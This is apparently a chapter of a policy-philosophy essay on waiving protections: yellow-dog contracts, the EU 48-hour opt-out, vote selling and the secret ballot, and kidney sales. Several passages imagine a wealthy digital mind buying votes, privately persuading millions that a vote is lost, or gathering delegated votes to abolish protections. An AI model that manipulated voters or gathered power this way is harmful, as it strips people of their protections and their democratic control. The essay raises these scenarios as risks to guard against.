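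Until the 1930s, many American firms required new workers to sign yellow-dog contracts, in which they promised not to join a union. One worker who signs to get a good job may hurt nobody. But if such contracts are legal, many firms will ask for them, and jobs without them may become so much worse that workers who care strongly about unions lose out. Congress made these contracts unenforceable in 1932.

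Suppose 100 workers hold a right that employers would like them to give up, and each worker values it at $2 an hour. A worker who keeps the right earns $20 an hour, minus 10 cents for each worker who signs it away. A worker who signs it away earns $3 an hour more than one who keeps it.

| Workers who sign | Keeper's pay | Keeper's pay plus value of the right | Signer's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.00 | $22.00 | none |
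| 1 | $19.90 | $21.90 | $22.90 |
| 50 | $15.00 | $17.00 | $18.00 |
| 100 | none | none | $13.00 |

Whatever the others do, a worker who signs gains $3, gives up a right worth $2 and lowers their own pay by 10 cents, for a net gain of 90 cents. So everyone signs. Each worker began with $20 and a right worth $2 and now has $13 and no right, a loss of $9. Each signature gives the signer 90 cents but costs the other 99 workers 10 cents each, or $9.90 in total. Because each colleague loses so little, nobody has much reason to object to any one contract. Votes that are unlikely to decide anything can sell cheaply for a similar reason.

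The trap depends on how much each signature lowers pay and how many workers there are. If each signature lowered pay by 1 cent, 100 signatures would cost each worker $1, cancelling the $1 by which the bonus exceeds the value of the right. Below 1 cent, everyone would be better off with the freedom to sign. At 10 cents a signature, a group of ten would break even and a smaller group would gain. The trap also disappears if the workers can hold one another to a promise not to sign. Unions are one way to do that, so losing the right to join one is especially harmful to workers.

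Some workers value a right more than others. Suppose ten of the workers value it at $5 an hour and keep it while the other ninety sign it away. The ten then see their pay fall from $20 to $11. Basu thinks these ten are the reason to consider a ban. A worker who accepts a dangerous job for extra money has made a reasonable choice, and courts should not treat them as the victim. The workers with a complaint are those who especially dread danger and can no longer find safe work on decent terms.

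The account so far leaves out employers. Their hourly wage bill falls from $2,000 to $1,300, a gain of $700. If they pay $3 for a signature, it is presumably worth at least $3 to them, which adds at least $300 to their gain. Workers lose $900 in all. On these numbers, the contracts make employers and workers together at least $100 an hour better off, and a ban would benefit workers at employers' expense. Basu's formal model avoids the problem by assuming that the contracts never make the other party better or worse off.

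An economist who cares only about the total would therefore allow the contracts. The Bet On It blog post *What If Firms Could Opt Out of Sexual Harassment Law?* predicts that small firms would soon opt out if they could, because workers rarely value the right to sue as much as employers value immunity. Even if that is true, every worker could end up worse off, as in the example. A larger total is also a weak reason to set aside a floor protection, since super-beneficiaries could give the same reason for taking everything.

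The example assumes that pay falls, and someone would have to show this for each real right. Some countries let firms in special export zones require workers to give up collective bargaining, and Basu says governments should permit this if no argument like the one in the example applies there. A ban that merely feels humane can push very poor people out of work. Refusing to enforce any contract between rich and poor would similarly hurt the poor, because the rich would stop lending to them and hiring them.

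### Opting out of the 48-hour week

The European Union's *Directive 2003/88/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), known as the Working Time Directive, is still in force. It requires member states to limit the working week to an average of 48 hours, including overtime, usually measured over up to four months. A worker may nevertheless agree individually to work longer if the member state allows it. The European Commission's *Re-exam of Directive 93/104/EC* (2003) sets out the safeguards, which date from the directive's 1993 version:

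- The employer must get the worker's agreement first.
- The employer may not penalise a worker who refuses.
- The employer must keep up-to-date records of everyone who works the longer hours.
- The authorities can inspect those records, and can restrict or prohibit the extra hours for reasons of health and safety.

Britain was the only country to use the opt-out when it first wrote the directive into national law. The British rules require a written agreement, which may run indefinitely. The worker can cancel it with seven days' notice, or up to three months' notice if the agreement says so. This makes the opt-out close to what Feinberg calls a revocable waiver, and the worker can also leave the job. Bailey could not cancel his agreement or leave his job without risking prison. Britain kept the opt-out when it left the EU.

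Even if workers can revoke an opt-out later, they may not have agreed to it freely. The European Commission cited several sources reporting that British employers commonly presented the opt-out together with the employment contract, and inferred that signing at that moment compromises a worker's freedom of choice. The rule against penalties protects workers from their employers, but applicants don't have an employer yet and may reasonably fear that they won't get the job if they refuse.

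Later proposals tried to restrict opt-outs from the EU's working-time limits. According to Parltrack's *Organisation of working time*, the Commission accepted an amendment that would have made an opt-out invalid if the worker signed it during probation. It rejected another that would have cut how long each opt-out lasted from one year to six months. The EU's institutions never agreed on a final text, so neither change became law.

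Some workers surely want long hours for the overtime pay. Someone saving for a house, for example, may gladly work sixty hours a week for a year. A legal limit without exceptions would stop them for the sake of colleagues who prefer to go home. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a state limit on working hours for a similar reason.

Basu replies that people may want such long hours because their pay is low. Suppose a family needs £420 a week, which takes 60 hours at £7 an hour. If a general limit of 48 hours makes labour scarcer and the wage rises to £8.75, the family earns the same amount in 48 hours. Workers who wanted 60 hours at the old wage would then welcome the limit. But if the wage rises only to £7.70, the family earns about £370, which is £50 too little. So the limit helps these families only if employers do not cut hours too sharply when wages rise,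 and that can vary by industry.

The directive's requirement of individual consent does not address the problem in the example of the hundred workers. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a trade union cannot consent on a worker's behalf. That protects workers from their representatives, but a person deciding alone ignores the effect on others. Each of the hundred workers would sign, even though all of them would vote against allowing the contracts if they decided together. A country could require both collective and individual consent, so that workers could opt out only if a collective agreement permitted it and they chose to. This would have been difficult in Britain, where collective agreements covered about 36% of workers, and 22% in the private sector, at the time of the Commission's review. Coverage in some other member states was close to 100%.

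The opt-out has since spread. According to *EU working time directive explained*, a guide from a time-tracking software company, the Commission counted fifteen member states that allowed it in 2023, and Denmark added a limited version in July 2024. Bulgaria, Estonia, Cyprus and Malta allowed it in every sector, and the other eleven only in jobs with a lot of on-call time, such as health care. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2000 and 2003 that time doctors spend on call at their workplace counts as working time, which made the limit much harder for hospitals to meet.

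### Wages below the minimum

American law is stricter about the minimum wage and overtime pay. In *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945), a night watchman had accepted late payment of his overtime and signed a release of all further claims. The Supreme Court held that he could still collect additional damages under the Fair Labor Standards Act. It reasoned partly that an employer should not gain an advantage over competitors by having workers more willing to waive their claims. This reasoning resembles Jackson's argument about peonage, although the watchman was free to quit and the sum was small.

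A minimum wage that workers could waive would hardly be a minimum, because any employer who wanted to pay less would ask for the waiver. Limits on hours are different. If workers could refuse a waiver without penalty and keep the same job at the same hourly rate, some would still sign up for extra hours to earn more, but almost nobody would agree to a lower wage. A worker who does agree to one most likely does so because the job depends on it, and safeguards for consent cannot remove that pressure without also removing the reason to sign.

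The test also helps in judging other offers a digital mind might make. If people would accept an offer even when they could refuse it without losing anything, the remaining worry is its effect on others. If they would accept only to avoid losing work, credit or housing, the state has reason to look at who controls those things. Creditors can put the same kind of pressure on people to sell a kidney.

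### Competing with minds that need less

If the number of digital minds keeps growing, they would push wages down towards their own running costs, as in the basic income case. If a human needs $12 an hour to live on and a digital mind needs 1/120 of that, the wage for work that both do equally well falls towards 10 cents an hour. A human who waives a $12 minimum wage can then compete only at a wage far too low to live on. The usual objection to a minimum wage, that it keeps willing people out of jobs they could live on, therefore no longer applies to that work.

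An AI system that does the same work at the same price lowers wages by the same amount whether or not it has morally important interests. Its moral status does affect how a state may respond. A state can tax or restrict a tool as it likes, but a digital mind may have its own claim to earn a living. Extending the human minimum wage to digital minds would protect human jobs by making digital minds too expensive to employ.

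Other jobs, perhaps including nurse, priest and waiter, may remain for humans because customers want a human to do them. People who lose other jobs will crowd into these, which makes the trap worse. If 100 workers all sign, each loses $9. If 150 people compete and all sign, each loses $14, assuming each signature still lowers pay by 10 cents. Rights that nobody can waive would matter most in these occupations.

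In occupations where digital minds set the going rate, a hundred human signatures no longer move the wage, so the 10-cent effect falls to zero and the trap disappears. If an employer there still pays $3 an hour extra for a right worth $2 to the worker, each worker who signs gains $1 an hour and no colleague loses anything. A ban would take that dollar from people who are already struggling. So the argument from competing workers, which is the best reason to stop people signing away rights at work, could weaken just as humans become a small part of the workforce. Protecting human living standards would then depend much more on income from outside work.

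Jackson's argument gives human workers a selfish reason to care about the freedom of digital ones. If the owners of digital minds could keep them at work whatever the conditions, humans in the same occupations would compete with bound labour, as free farm hands in Alabama did. A right to quit, with somewhere to go, would let digital minds hold out for better terms. This would help human workers only in part, because a free digital mind would still need far less to live on, and one designed to love its work might never quit.

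Genicot's model is also relevant to the offer of lifelong support in return for obedience. Suppose a rich digital mind makes this offer to everyone, permanently and on decent terms. Anyone who defaults on a loan could then accept it and live comfortably, so lenders who rely on the threat of refusing future credit may stop lending to people without assets. Those people would lose a way to get through a bad year independently, even if they never wanted a master. Lenders that can predict repayment well, or collect directly from wages, would be less vulnerable, and digital minds might be good at both. The effect on credit would therefore depend on whether such lenders exist and compete, which a state could check before deciding whether to allow the offer.

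## Selling a vote

In the second offer, a rich digital mind pays cash for a person's vote. A worker who signs away a right lowers everyone else's pay by a few cents, but a single vote usually has no effect, because one ballot rarely decides an election. The seller therefore gives up almost nothing and may accept a very low price. The danger is that votes together decide whether the other basic protections survive, so a buyer who collects enough votes can take protections from everyone, including people who refused to sell.

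### The case for a market in votes

Several philosophers now defend the outright sale of votes, though Michael Sandel remarked in 1998 that nobody did. Christopher Freiman, one of these defenders, summarises his arguments in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Vote Markets*. He argues that a sale benefits both parties, since the seller prefers the money and the buyer prefers the vote. Citizens may already use their votes almost as they please, even to support terrible candidates, so he sees no obvious reason to stop them selling.

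Freiman also thinks that a market in votes would reflect how strongly people care. Suppose 51% of voters slightly prefer candidate A and 49% strongly prefer candidate B. If B's supporters could buy votes, B would win, which is plausibly the better result. Politicians already win support by promising subsidies. If a candidate may offer a group of voters $1,000 each in subsidies, Freiman asks, why not $1,000 each in cash?

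Economists have designed ways to measure strength of feeling without money. Jeffers (2022), in *Impartiality and democracy*, describes a version of quadratic voting in which every voter gets credits to spread across several issues. One vote on an issue takes one credit, two votes take four and three take nine, so people can concentrate on what matters most to them. Jeffers worries that this would favour voters with a personal stake over disinterested ones. But the system gives rich people no advantage, so wanting to measure strength of feeling is a weak reason to let people sell their votes for cash.

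The economist Greg Mankiw objects that selling a vote can change who wins and so harm people who had no part in the sale. In *Voting, Vote-Selling, and Externalities* (Bet On It), Bryan Caplan replies that the harm comes from voting itself, since a foolish vote does as much damage when nobody has paid for it. He concludes that anyone who fears vote-selling should fear voting too.

Caplan is right that a bought ballot does no more harm than an identical free one, but payment changes which ballots people cast. Few humans would vote to abolish their own protections for nothing, though many more might for money. Caplan also cites the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who argued on the same grounds for limiting the vote to well-informed people. Humans who rely on basic protections should be wary of that principle, because digital minds might easily pass a knowledge test that most humans would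 fail.

### Rich buyers and poor sellers

The most common objection to vote markets is that the rich would buy the votes of the poor. Freiman answers that money already buys influence through donations and advertising, and that democracies could regulate vote sales as they regulate this spending, for example by limiting how many votes one person may buy.

Archer and Wilson (2014), in *Against Vote Markets*, reply that the ban on selling votes may be one of the regulations that limit the political influence of money. Similarly, someone who wants to lift gun controls can't argue that existing laws already restrain violent crime, because gun controls are among those laws. They also doubt that regulation would work as well on vote sales as on donations. A state can reduce the influence of party donors by funding parties from taxes. But if it gave every citizen an equal sum for buying votes, poor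 people would still feel more pressure to sell their own. Finally, they think it matters why a state tolerates unequal influence. Letting rich people own newspapers gives them extra influence, but banning private media would destroy free speech. They see no value of similar importance that requires a market in votes.

The philosopher James Stacey Taylor, who is no advocate of vote markets, tried to design one that the rich could not dominate. Archer, Engelen and Ivanković (2017), in *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth*, test the design on Taylor's imaginary society of 100 people:

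| Class | People | Typical wealth | Price of one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30 | $10,000 | $1 |
| Middle | 60 | $500,000 | $50 |
| Rich | 10 | $100 million | $10,000 |

The price of a vote rises with the seller's wealth, so that everyone is about equally tempted to sell. To stop buyers collecting only the cheap votes, Taylor requires them to buy packages of three votes from poor people, six from middle-class people and one from a rich person. At least two buyers with equal budgets must also compete, so that sellers can choose between them on policy.

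A package costs $10,303, which is more than a poor person owns. One rich person could buy all 100 votes for $103,030, or about 0.1% of their wealth. Eleven poor people would have to pool nearly everything they had to do the same. The scheme also pays a rich seller 10,000 times as much as a poor one. Archer and colleagues consider further restrictions, such as allowing only political parties to buy and capping their budgets. These could prevent domination by the rich, but parties would then mostly pay for votes they would have won anyway, and individuals could no longer express strong preferences by buying votes. Archer and colleagues conclude that a vote market can avoid rule by the rich only by giving up most of its supposed benefits.

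Digital minds would make the problem worse because they might be far richer than any human. One with $100 billion could buy every vote in Taylor's society for about a millionth of its wealth, and no human party could match its budget.

### Removing a floor for $1,000

A vote may sell too cheaply even among equally rich people. Suppose 1,000 such people each value a floor protection at $10,000. The protection stands unless at least 501 of them vote to abolish it, and none of them wants it abolished. A buyer who does want that offers everyone the same contract, which pays $1 for a vote to abolish, or $10,001 if that vote is decisive, meaning that the protection would have survived without it.

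Each voter can work out what to do without knowing what anyone else will do:

| Other voters who sell | Keep the vote | Sell the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 499 or fewer | Floor stands: $0 | Floor stands: +$1 |
| Exactly 500 | Floor stands: $0 | Floor falls: −$10,000 + $10,001 = +$1 |
| 501 or more | Floor falls: −$10,000 | Floor falls: −$10,000 + $1 = −$9,999 |

Each voter does $1 better by selling in every row, so everybody sells. With 1,000 votes for abolition, no single vote is decisive, so the buyer never has to pay the larger sum. The buyer spends $1,000 and the voters lose $10 million.

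The economist Ernesto Dal Bó devised this kind of offer. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbours voting on whether to sell a shared green area to a developer at a terrible price. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote decides the outcome, and gets the land almost free. The result holds for groups of any size and for any voting rule short of unanimity. Raising the threshold for abolishing the floor from 501 votes to 900 would therefore not defeat this offer, since all 1,000 people would still sell their votes.

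The neighbours may fall into the trap even if they understand it. If they agree over dinner to vote no, each gains a penny by breaking the agreement, whether or not the others keep it. A single owner would have refused the developer's price, so dividing a decision among many people can make it cheaper to corrupt.

A buyer may not need complicated promises about decisive votes. In Neeman's *The Freedom to Contract and the Free-Rider Problem* (1999), a large foreign corporation offers every voter the same small sum. If it offers $1, the 1,000 voters could end up in either of two stable situations. In one, everybody sells and the floor falls. In the other, exactly 500 people sell and 500 refuse, each of whom knows that the floor would fall if they sold too.

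Neeman thinks the second situation is too fragile to last in a large group, because those who refuse to sell have to believe that their vote matters. If some people always sell and others never do, nobody can be sure of the count. As the electorate grows, uncertainty about the share of people who sell shrinks, but the range in which one vote matters shrinks faster. The chance that one vote will decide the outcome therefore falls towards zero, and ordinary voters sell for any amount, however small.

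How large the group must be depends on what people expect. Suppose each of the 1,000 voters thinks every other voter is equally likely to sell or refuse. The chance that exactly 500 of the other 999 will sell is then about 2.5%. Selling therefore carries a 2.5% risk of losing $10,000, an expected loss of about $250, so an offer of $1 fails. With a million voters, the chance is about 0.08%, and $8 is enough. But if the 1,000 voters think each of the others has a 60% chance of selling, the chance of being decisive falls below one in a billion, and almost any offer is enough.

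A buyer can save money by convincing people that the vote is already lost, because people will sell for less if they think their own vote is unlikely to matter. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* gives the example of the American union leader Hoffa, who according to testimony tried to persuade jurors that he had already bought the jury. For the same reason, buying more votes than necessary can be cheaper overall. A digital mind that talked privately with millions of voters could efficiently spread the impression that the vote is already lost.

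### What protects voters from such a buyer

Dal Bó's buyer succeeds for $1,000 only under favourable conditions. The buyer must see how each person voted, the voters must not be able to bind one another, and they must care only about money and the result. Applying Dal Bó's results to the 1,000 voters shows roughly how much it would cost to be certain of abolishing the floor if these conditions changed:

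| Situation | Cost to the buyer |
|---|---|
| The buyer can reward decisive votes separately | $1,000 |
| Voting for abolition also costs each voter $500 in guilt or reputation | $500,000 |
| A majority can switch to a unanimity rule before the vote | $5 million |
| The buyer can pay only for each person's vote, or only for the overall result | $5.01 million |
| Abolition requires every vote | $10 million |

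To be certain of the result, the buyer has to pay the $5.01 million, enough to compensate 501 people in full. As Neeman's argument shows, a buyer willing to rely on voters' pessimism might pay far less.

Unanimity gives the strongest protection because it makes every vote decisive. But it lets one person block any change to the floor, including an improvement. It also protects only people who vote. A super-beneficiary that gained $1 billion from abolishing the floor could pay every voter $10,001 and leave them all better off, while their children would lose the protection without being consulted.

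Voters can also defend themselves with a binding contract. If all 1,000 agreed to pay a $10,000 penalty for selling, the buyer would have to cover that penalty too, raising the cost to about $10 million. Dal Bó suggests that legislators form political parties partly to enforce such bargains. Ordinary voters would find this harder, because each might prefer to leave the signing to others. A law against selling votes solves that problem by binding everyone.

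The buyer's promise also has to be credible. If exactly 501 people sold, each of their votes would be decisive and the buyer would owe them $5,010,501. Voters might doubt that it would pay, especially since a buyer with enough votes to abolish their protections might also have enough to cancel its debts. If they didn't trust the promise, the offer would be worth only $1 to them, and their decision to sell would again depend on what they expected others to do. But treaty bots, which help honest parties trust one another, could help this buyer too. A digital mind could place the money with a bot that released it automatically. All 1,000 people would then sell, and the buyer would get nearly all of its money back.

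Competition between buyers raises the price of a vote. Someone who valued the floor could bid against the buyer, although Dal Bó notes that the buyer can still get votes cheaply if entering the contest costs a rival even a little. Neeman also finds that competition reduces the damage but does not always prevent it. A supporter of the floor would also have to pay for something that benefits everyone, and most people would rather let somebody else pay.

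### The secret ballot

A simpler defence is the secret ballot, which stops a buyer from seeing how people vote. A seller can take the money and vote as they like, so buyers won't pay much. Secrecy protects voters even from a digital mind that could enforce a void contract without the courts, because it cannot tell whether a seller has broken the promise.

Ballot secrecy is a protection that voters must not be able to waive, because one person's waiver puts pressure on others. If voters could choose to show their ballots, buyers would pay only those who did, and employers could treat refusal as a sign of disloyalty. People may tell anyone how they voted, but the system works only if they cannot prove it.

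According to Neeman, vote-buying was common in Britain until the Ballot Act of 1872 introduced secret voting, and in the United States until the end of the nineteenth century. Lewis Carroll, who also wrote on voting theory, said in 1881 that the secret ballot had probably reduced bribery a great deal.

The economist Jac Heckelman estimated in 1995 that the secret ballot lowered turnout in American elections for governor by about seven percentage points. That fits the idea that parties had been paying people to vote and stopped once they could no longer check how those people voted. But turnout could also have fallen because the new official ballots were hard to use for people who could not read, and because some states were restricting voting in other ways at the time.

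Evidence from Chile is more direct. Before a 1958 reform introduced a single official ballot, Chilean parties printed their own ballot papers, so landowners could see which ones their workers used. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found that right-wing parties had done better where many farm workers lived as tenants on large estates, and that this advantage disappeared after the reform. Land prices in those areas also fell relative to prices elsewhere. The natural explanation is that buyers of an estate had been paying partly for its workers' votes.

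Secrecy also complicates Freiman's argument from liberty. Taylor points out that legalising vote sales would not create a market unless the state also gave buyers a way to confirm that sellers had voted as promised. Freiman is therefore asking for more than freedom from interference, and needs a positive argument for changing how elections work. Jeffers reports Nicolas Maloberti's objection to a scheme that might seem to avoid this problem, in which people trade vote coupons and ballots stay secret. Someone who turns down a generous offer for their coupon reveals something about their politics, which politicians and employers could use to reward or intimidate them.

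A secret ballot does not rule out vote buying. A buyer can see who turns up, and can pay opponents of abolishing the floor to stay at home. This works if abolition needs only a majority of the votes cast, but it fails if abolition needs 501 of all 1,000 voters, because staying at home then has the same effect as voting to keep the floor. A buyer can also make payment depend on the overall result, which is public. And if a digital mind could reliably predict someone's vote from their messages and conversations, it might not need to see the ballot. Voting from a phone that the digital mind helped to run would be riskier still.

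Legislatures usually vote in public so that citizens can judge their representatives. Dal Bó argues that this makes sense when representatives face a strong threat of losing office and voters are well informed, but that ordinary citizens, who represent only themselves, should vote in secret. Someone who cannot buy citizens' votes may therefore try to buy their representatives' votes, which is a reason to require a popular vote before anyone can abolish a floor protection.

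### One election or every election

People who sell their votes for a single election can still vote to restore the floor of basic protections at the next one if they regret the result. A permanent sale removes that chance, because the buyer also controls the votes that could undo its victory. Yet each seller might charge little extra for a permanent sale, since one vote is unlikely to decide any later election either.

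A buyer with a temporary majority could also make its power permanent by ending the secret ballot or giving votes to millions of copies of itself. So selling a vote for even one election can be risky if the winner can change the voting rules. Not voting for a year doesn't create this danger, because nobody else gains the vote. Most countries don't require people to vote, and the case against selling votes doesn't depend on requiring it.

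The argument about decisive votes supports a ban only where many people hold small shares of a collective decision. It does not apply to selling a car, because the seller bears the loss. It also does not show that every purchased vote does harm. If the buyer wanted to strengthen basic protections, the same contract would help the voters, although they would still have given the buyer control of the decision.

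### Voting against one's own judgment

Some philosophers think that selling votes would be wrong even if everyone were equally rich and nobody were tricked. Neeman and Orosel (2007) mention the view that votes belong to the whole community, so individuals have no right to sell them. Jeffers compares voters to jurors, who may decide whether a defendant is guilty but may not sell that decision, because juries exist to do justice, not to enrich their members. On such views, votes would be market-inalienable, meaning that they should not be bought or sold.

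*Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2022) makes a different argument, using a story about three campers who vote on whether to make fishing rods or bows. Two prefer rods, but the third pays one of them a small sum to vote for bows, and bows win. The remaining camper can reasonably complain that the vote did not settle their disagreement fairly, because the seller still thought rods were the better choice. On this view, citizens should treat one another as equals whose opinions about what to do together all count. Buying a vote treats the seller's opinion as an obstacle, and the remaining camper is outvoted even though most of the group prefers rods.

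The argument does not apply to every trade. If one camper cares about dinner and another about firewood duty, they may swap votes, because each still votes according to what they want the group to decide. It does apply to people who vote a certain way only to please someone they admire. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts this but thinks a ban on such voting would be much harder to enforce.

Lippert-Rasmussen asks whether people could sell their votes in a collective decision to permit vote sales. If they could, the result might not bind those who objected. If they could not, the market's legitimacy would depend on a vote in which sales were banned. A digital mind should therefore not be able to buy votes in a decision on whether to legalize vote buying.

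### Entrusting a vote to a wiser adviser

A person might take no money and vote as a digital mind recommends because they think it understands politics better. Lippert-Rasmussen's distinction helps separate this from a sale. A seller votes for one result while preferring another, whereas someone who follows an adviser has come to believe that the recommended result is better, as people already do when they trust a well-informed friend. The follower's vote still expresses their own view, even though they could not defend it in detail.

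Relying on an adviser differs from giving up a vote only while the voter can change their mind. Someone who asks for advice before each election and then votes in secret keeps that power. Letting the adviser cast the ballot, with the right to cancel the arrangement at any time, is something like a revocable waiver. Someone who signs over their vote permanently has relinquished it, even if nobody paid them. An adviser that rewards people for following its advice, or profits from the result without telling them, comes close to buying their votes.

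Delegating votes can also concentrate power as much as buying them does. If 501 of the 1,000 voters follow the same digital mind, it can abolish the floor without paying anyone. Each of them may reasonably trust it, and any one of their votes would probably not have changed the result. But they have replaced 501 separate judgments with one, and if the digital mind is wrong or dishonest, the other 499 people lose their protections too.

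In November 2026, AI company leaders argued about the related question of whether humanity should hand authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that society would want AI to take over life-critical decisions, though Amodei had also said humans should often stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said people should keep their agency over the future. Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

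Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI carrying out a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published.

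Nobody in that dispute proposed selling votes, and Amodei's distinction is less clear for voting than for driving. Choosing how to fill in one ballot looks like a task that a person might reasonably give to an assistant, but an assistant that does it for most of the electorate is governing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand politics or finance at all. Voters who no longer understood politics could still dismiss their adviser, but they would have little basis for deciding when.

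A state could let people follow any advice they like but require them to cast their own ballots in secret. If it let digital minds vote on people's behalf, it could limit how many votes each one may cast, counting all its copies as one, and bar them from voting on the basic protections themselves. People could still trust a digital mind, but their trust would not directly give it the power to abolish their protections.

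## Selling a kidney

A voter can refuse to sell their vote without anyone knowing, because the ballot is secret. But where kidneys can be sold, creditors and relatives know that someone with two healthy kidneys could raise money, and they can ask why that person hasn't. An offer to buy a kidney can therefore harm someone who turns it down. It can also leave someone who sensibly accepts it worse off than if nobody had made the offer.

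### What happened to the sellers

In 2002 the medical journal *JAMA* published a survey by Madhav Goyal and colleagues of 305 people in Chennai, in south India, who had sold a kidney an average of six years earlier. *Imposing options on people in poverty* (Rippon 2014) reports that 96% had sold to pay off debts. Buyers had promised an average of $1,500 but paid about $1,000, according to Rediff, and poorer sellers got less because people who need cash at once cannot hold out for more. Three quarters of the sellers were still in debt when surveyed, average family income had fallen by a third, the health of 86% had worsened, and 79% would not recommend selling a kidney.

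Goyal and colleagues surveyed only people who had sold a kidney, so they could not show that selling caused these losses. Families that sell a kidney to pay debts are already in trouble, and some would have become poorer anyway. But the survey shows that the money seldom got sellers out of debt for good. The survey may also understate how many sellers acted under pressure. Goyal told VOA that relatives were often in the room, so some women may not have felt able to admit coercion.

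The anthropologist Lawrence Cohen interviewed thirty sellers in Chennai, and all of them were back in debt. *Where It Hurts* (Cohen, 2003) describes five women who each received 32,500 rupees, then about $1,200. Four had gone through a clinic that explained the operation, bypassed brokers and offered two years of free follow-up care. Another anthropologist who studied the clinic found no evidence that it cheated people. The women's money still ran out, so fraud cannot fully explain the sellers' debt. The women said they would sell another kidney if they had one to give, because they would have to.

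Cohen also suspected that moneylenders were counting kidneys as collateral and might call in debts more aggressively in neighbourhoods where many people had sold. If so, some sellers faced a debt crisis only because kidneys could be sold. Testing this would require loan records from neighbourhoods with and without a kidney trade. Cohen worked through an interpreter who had once recruited sellers for the clinic, and he warned that people hoping for help from a well-off foreigner might have emphasized their poverty.

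Moazam, Zaman and Jafarey (2009), in *Conversations with Kidney Vendors in Pakistan*, found social and psychological harm to sellers, their families and their communities. Interviews like these can reveal harms that a questionnaire misses, but not how common each one is.

Iran is the exception to the general ban, with a legal, regulated system of paid donation. *Organ Sales and Moral Travails* (Hippen, 2008) traces it to the cost of dialysis after the 1979 revolution and the war with Iraq, when paying for transplants became cheaper. Sellers there do not have to deal with criminals, but the bioethicist Julian Koplin, quoted by BioEdge, says that they report pressure from moneylenders, husbands and other relatives, as black-market sellers do. Legal status alone therefore does not remove the pressure, though such reports cannot show whether legalisation increased or reduced it.

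The shortage behind these markets is severe. *Organ Markets, Options, and an Over-Inclusiveness Objection* (Damgaard Thaysen and Sønderholm 2024) reports that 103,223 people in the United States were waiting for an organ in 2024 and that seventeen died each day. Congress has so far moved further on protecting donors than on paying them. The PKD Foundation (2026) announced in December that the Senate had passed the Living Donor Protection Act, which removes insurance and medical-leave barriers for living donors. Supporters of rewarding donors reintroduced a separate bill, the End Kidney Deaths Act, in April 2025 (Hunner 2025, *Let's end kidney deaths*).

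### Better off without the choice

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that an extra option can hurt even someone who chooses well and is free to ignore it. Suppose an employer wants a pay cut, and the union's members have made clear that they will never approve one. The employer may then settle without it. But if the union leader has the power to concede, the employer can hold out, and the leader must choose between a cut and a strike. Either is worse for the union than the settlement it would have had if its leader had been unable to concede.

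The philosopher Gerald Dworkin extended the point beyond bargaining in 1982. A night cashier is better off without the key to the safe. He would not misuse it, but a robber who knows he has it will threaten him. If that happens, the cashier is right to open the safe, and he can consistently wish he had never had the key.

Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* (1992) adds that an offer takes away an option even when nobody uses threats. Someone invited to dinner can accept or refuse, but can no longer be absent by default, as they are on every other night. Refusing is different from never being asked, and it may be worse than going.

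Writing about euthanasia, the philosopher J. David Velleman argued that people normally treat a sick person's existence as a given. If the law lets that person choose to die, staying alive also becomes a choice, which others can ask them to justify. In a culture that prizes independence, many patients would struggle to justify it, especially to relatives who bear the cost of their care. Even if the relatives say nothing, the patient will guess what they think. A patient who fears losing their respect, and with it the company that makes life worth living, may reasonably choose to die, though it would have been best never to have had the choice.

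Velleman compares this to duelling. Where duels are legal and honour matters, a man may have good reason to accept a challenge, because refusing would disgrace him. A ban prevents duels and also removes most of the reasons for fighting them, since not duelling is no disgrace when nobody can duel.

Asking people first whether they want the option does not help. For example, asking a friend whether he would like an invitation is nearly as awkward as inviting him.

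Critics often call such bans paternalistic. A rule is paternalistic, in the sense people object to, if it takes away an option because its holder might use it unwisely. Velleman assumes that patients never choose wrongly, so he cannot be protecting them from their own mistakes. He wants to prevent the harm that other people do to them by making the offer.

Velleman exempts the right to refuse medical treatment from his argument. Treating people against their will is assault, so he thinks society must accept the harm that some patients may suffer from having the choice. He weighs the harms of offering euthanasia only because he denies that people have a moral right to end their lives. Anyone who thinks people have a moral right to sell a kidney can therefore accept everything he says about options and still oppose a ban.

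### When the rent is due

Rippon applies this reasoning to organ sales. He argues that even if selling a kidney is a poor person's best option, it doesn't follow that they would be worse off without that option. He is responding to the popular argument that poor people who would sell must regard every alternative as worse, so a ban leaves them worse off by their own judgment, and overruling them would be paternalistic.

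Suppose a woman owes a moneylender $1,000. If nobody can sell a kidney, the most he can get from her is $20 a month, so he accepts that. Once kidneys sell for $1,000, he demands the whole sum immediately and threatens to seize her home. She would rather sell a kidney than lose her home, so selling is her best choice, though she would have preferred to keep making the monthly payments.

Rippon expects such demands to come from public bodies as well as private lenders. He asks whether courts would grant bankruptcy protection, or welfare offices would pay benefits, to someone who could still sell an organ. He also asks whether a judge could order a sale to cover taxes or child support. Charities might turn people away too. At present, nobody can reasonably criticise a tenant for not selling a kidney to pay the rent.

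Anything people can sell may attract the same pressure, but Rippon does not want to abolish markets. He treats organs differently for two reasons. People care a great deal about being able to veto what others do to the inside of their bodies, which is why surgery requires consent. Removing a kidney also carries about a 1 in 3,000 risk of death, and a market would place most of that risk on the poor.

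Janet Radcliffe Richards, a philosopher who opposes a total ban, accepts that a plausible case for one would take roughly this form. But she objects that bans are paternalistic in practice, because governments imposed them without consulting anyone. Rippon answers that citizens should vote on whether his argument persuades them. This only partly answers her objection, since people who might need to sell are a minority and could easily lose the vote. It would help to ask them separately whether they want the market to exist, which is a different question from whether they would sell if it did.

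### Would a ban take away the best option?

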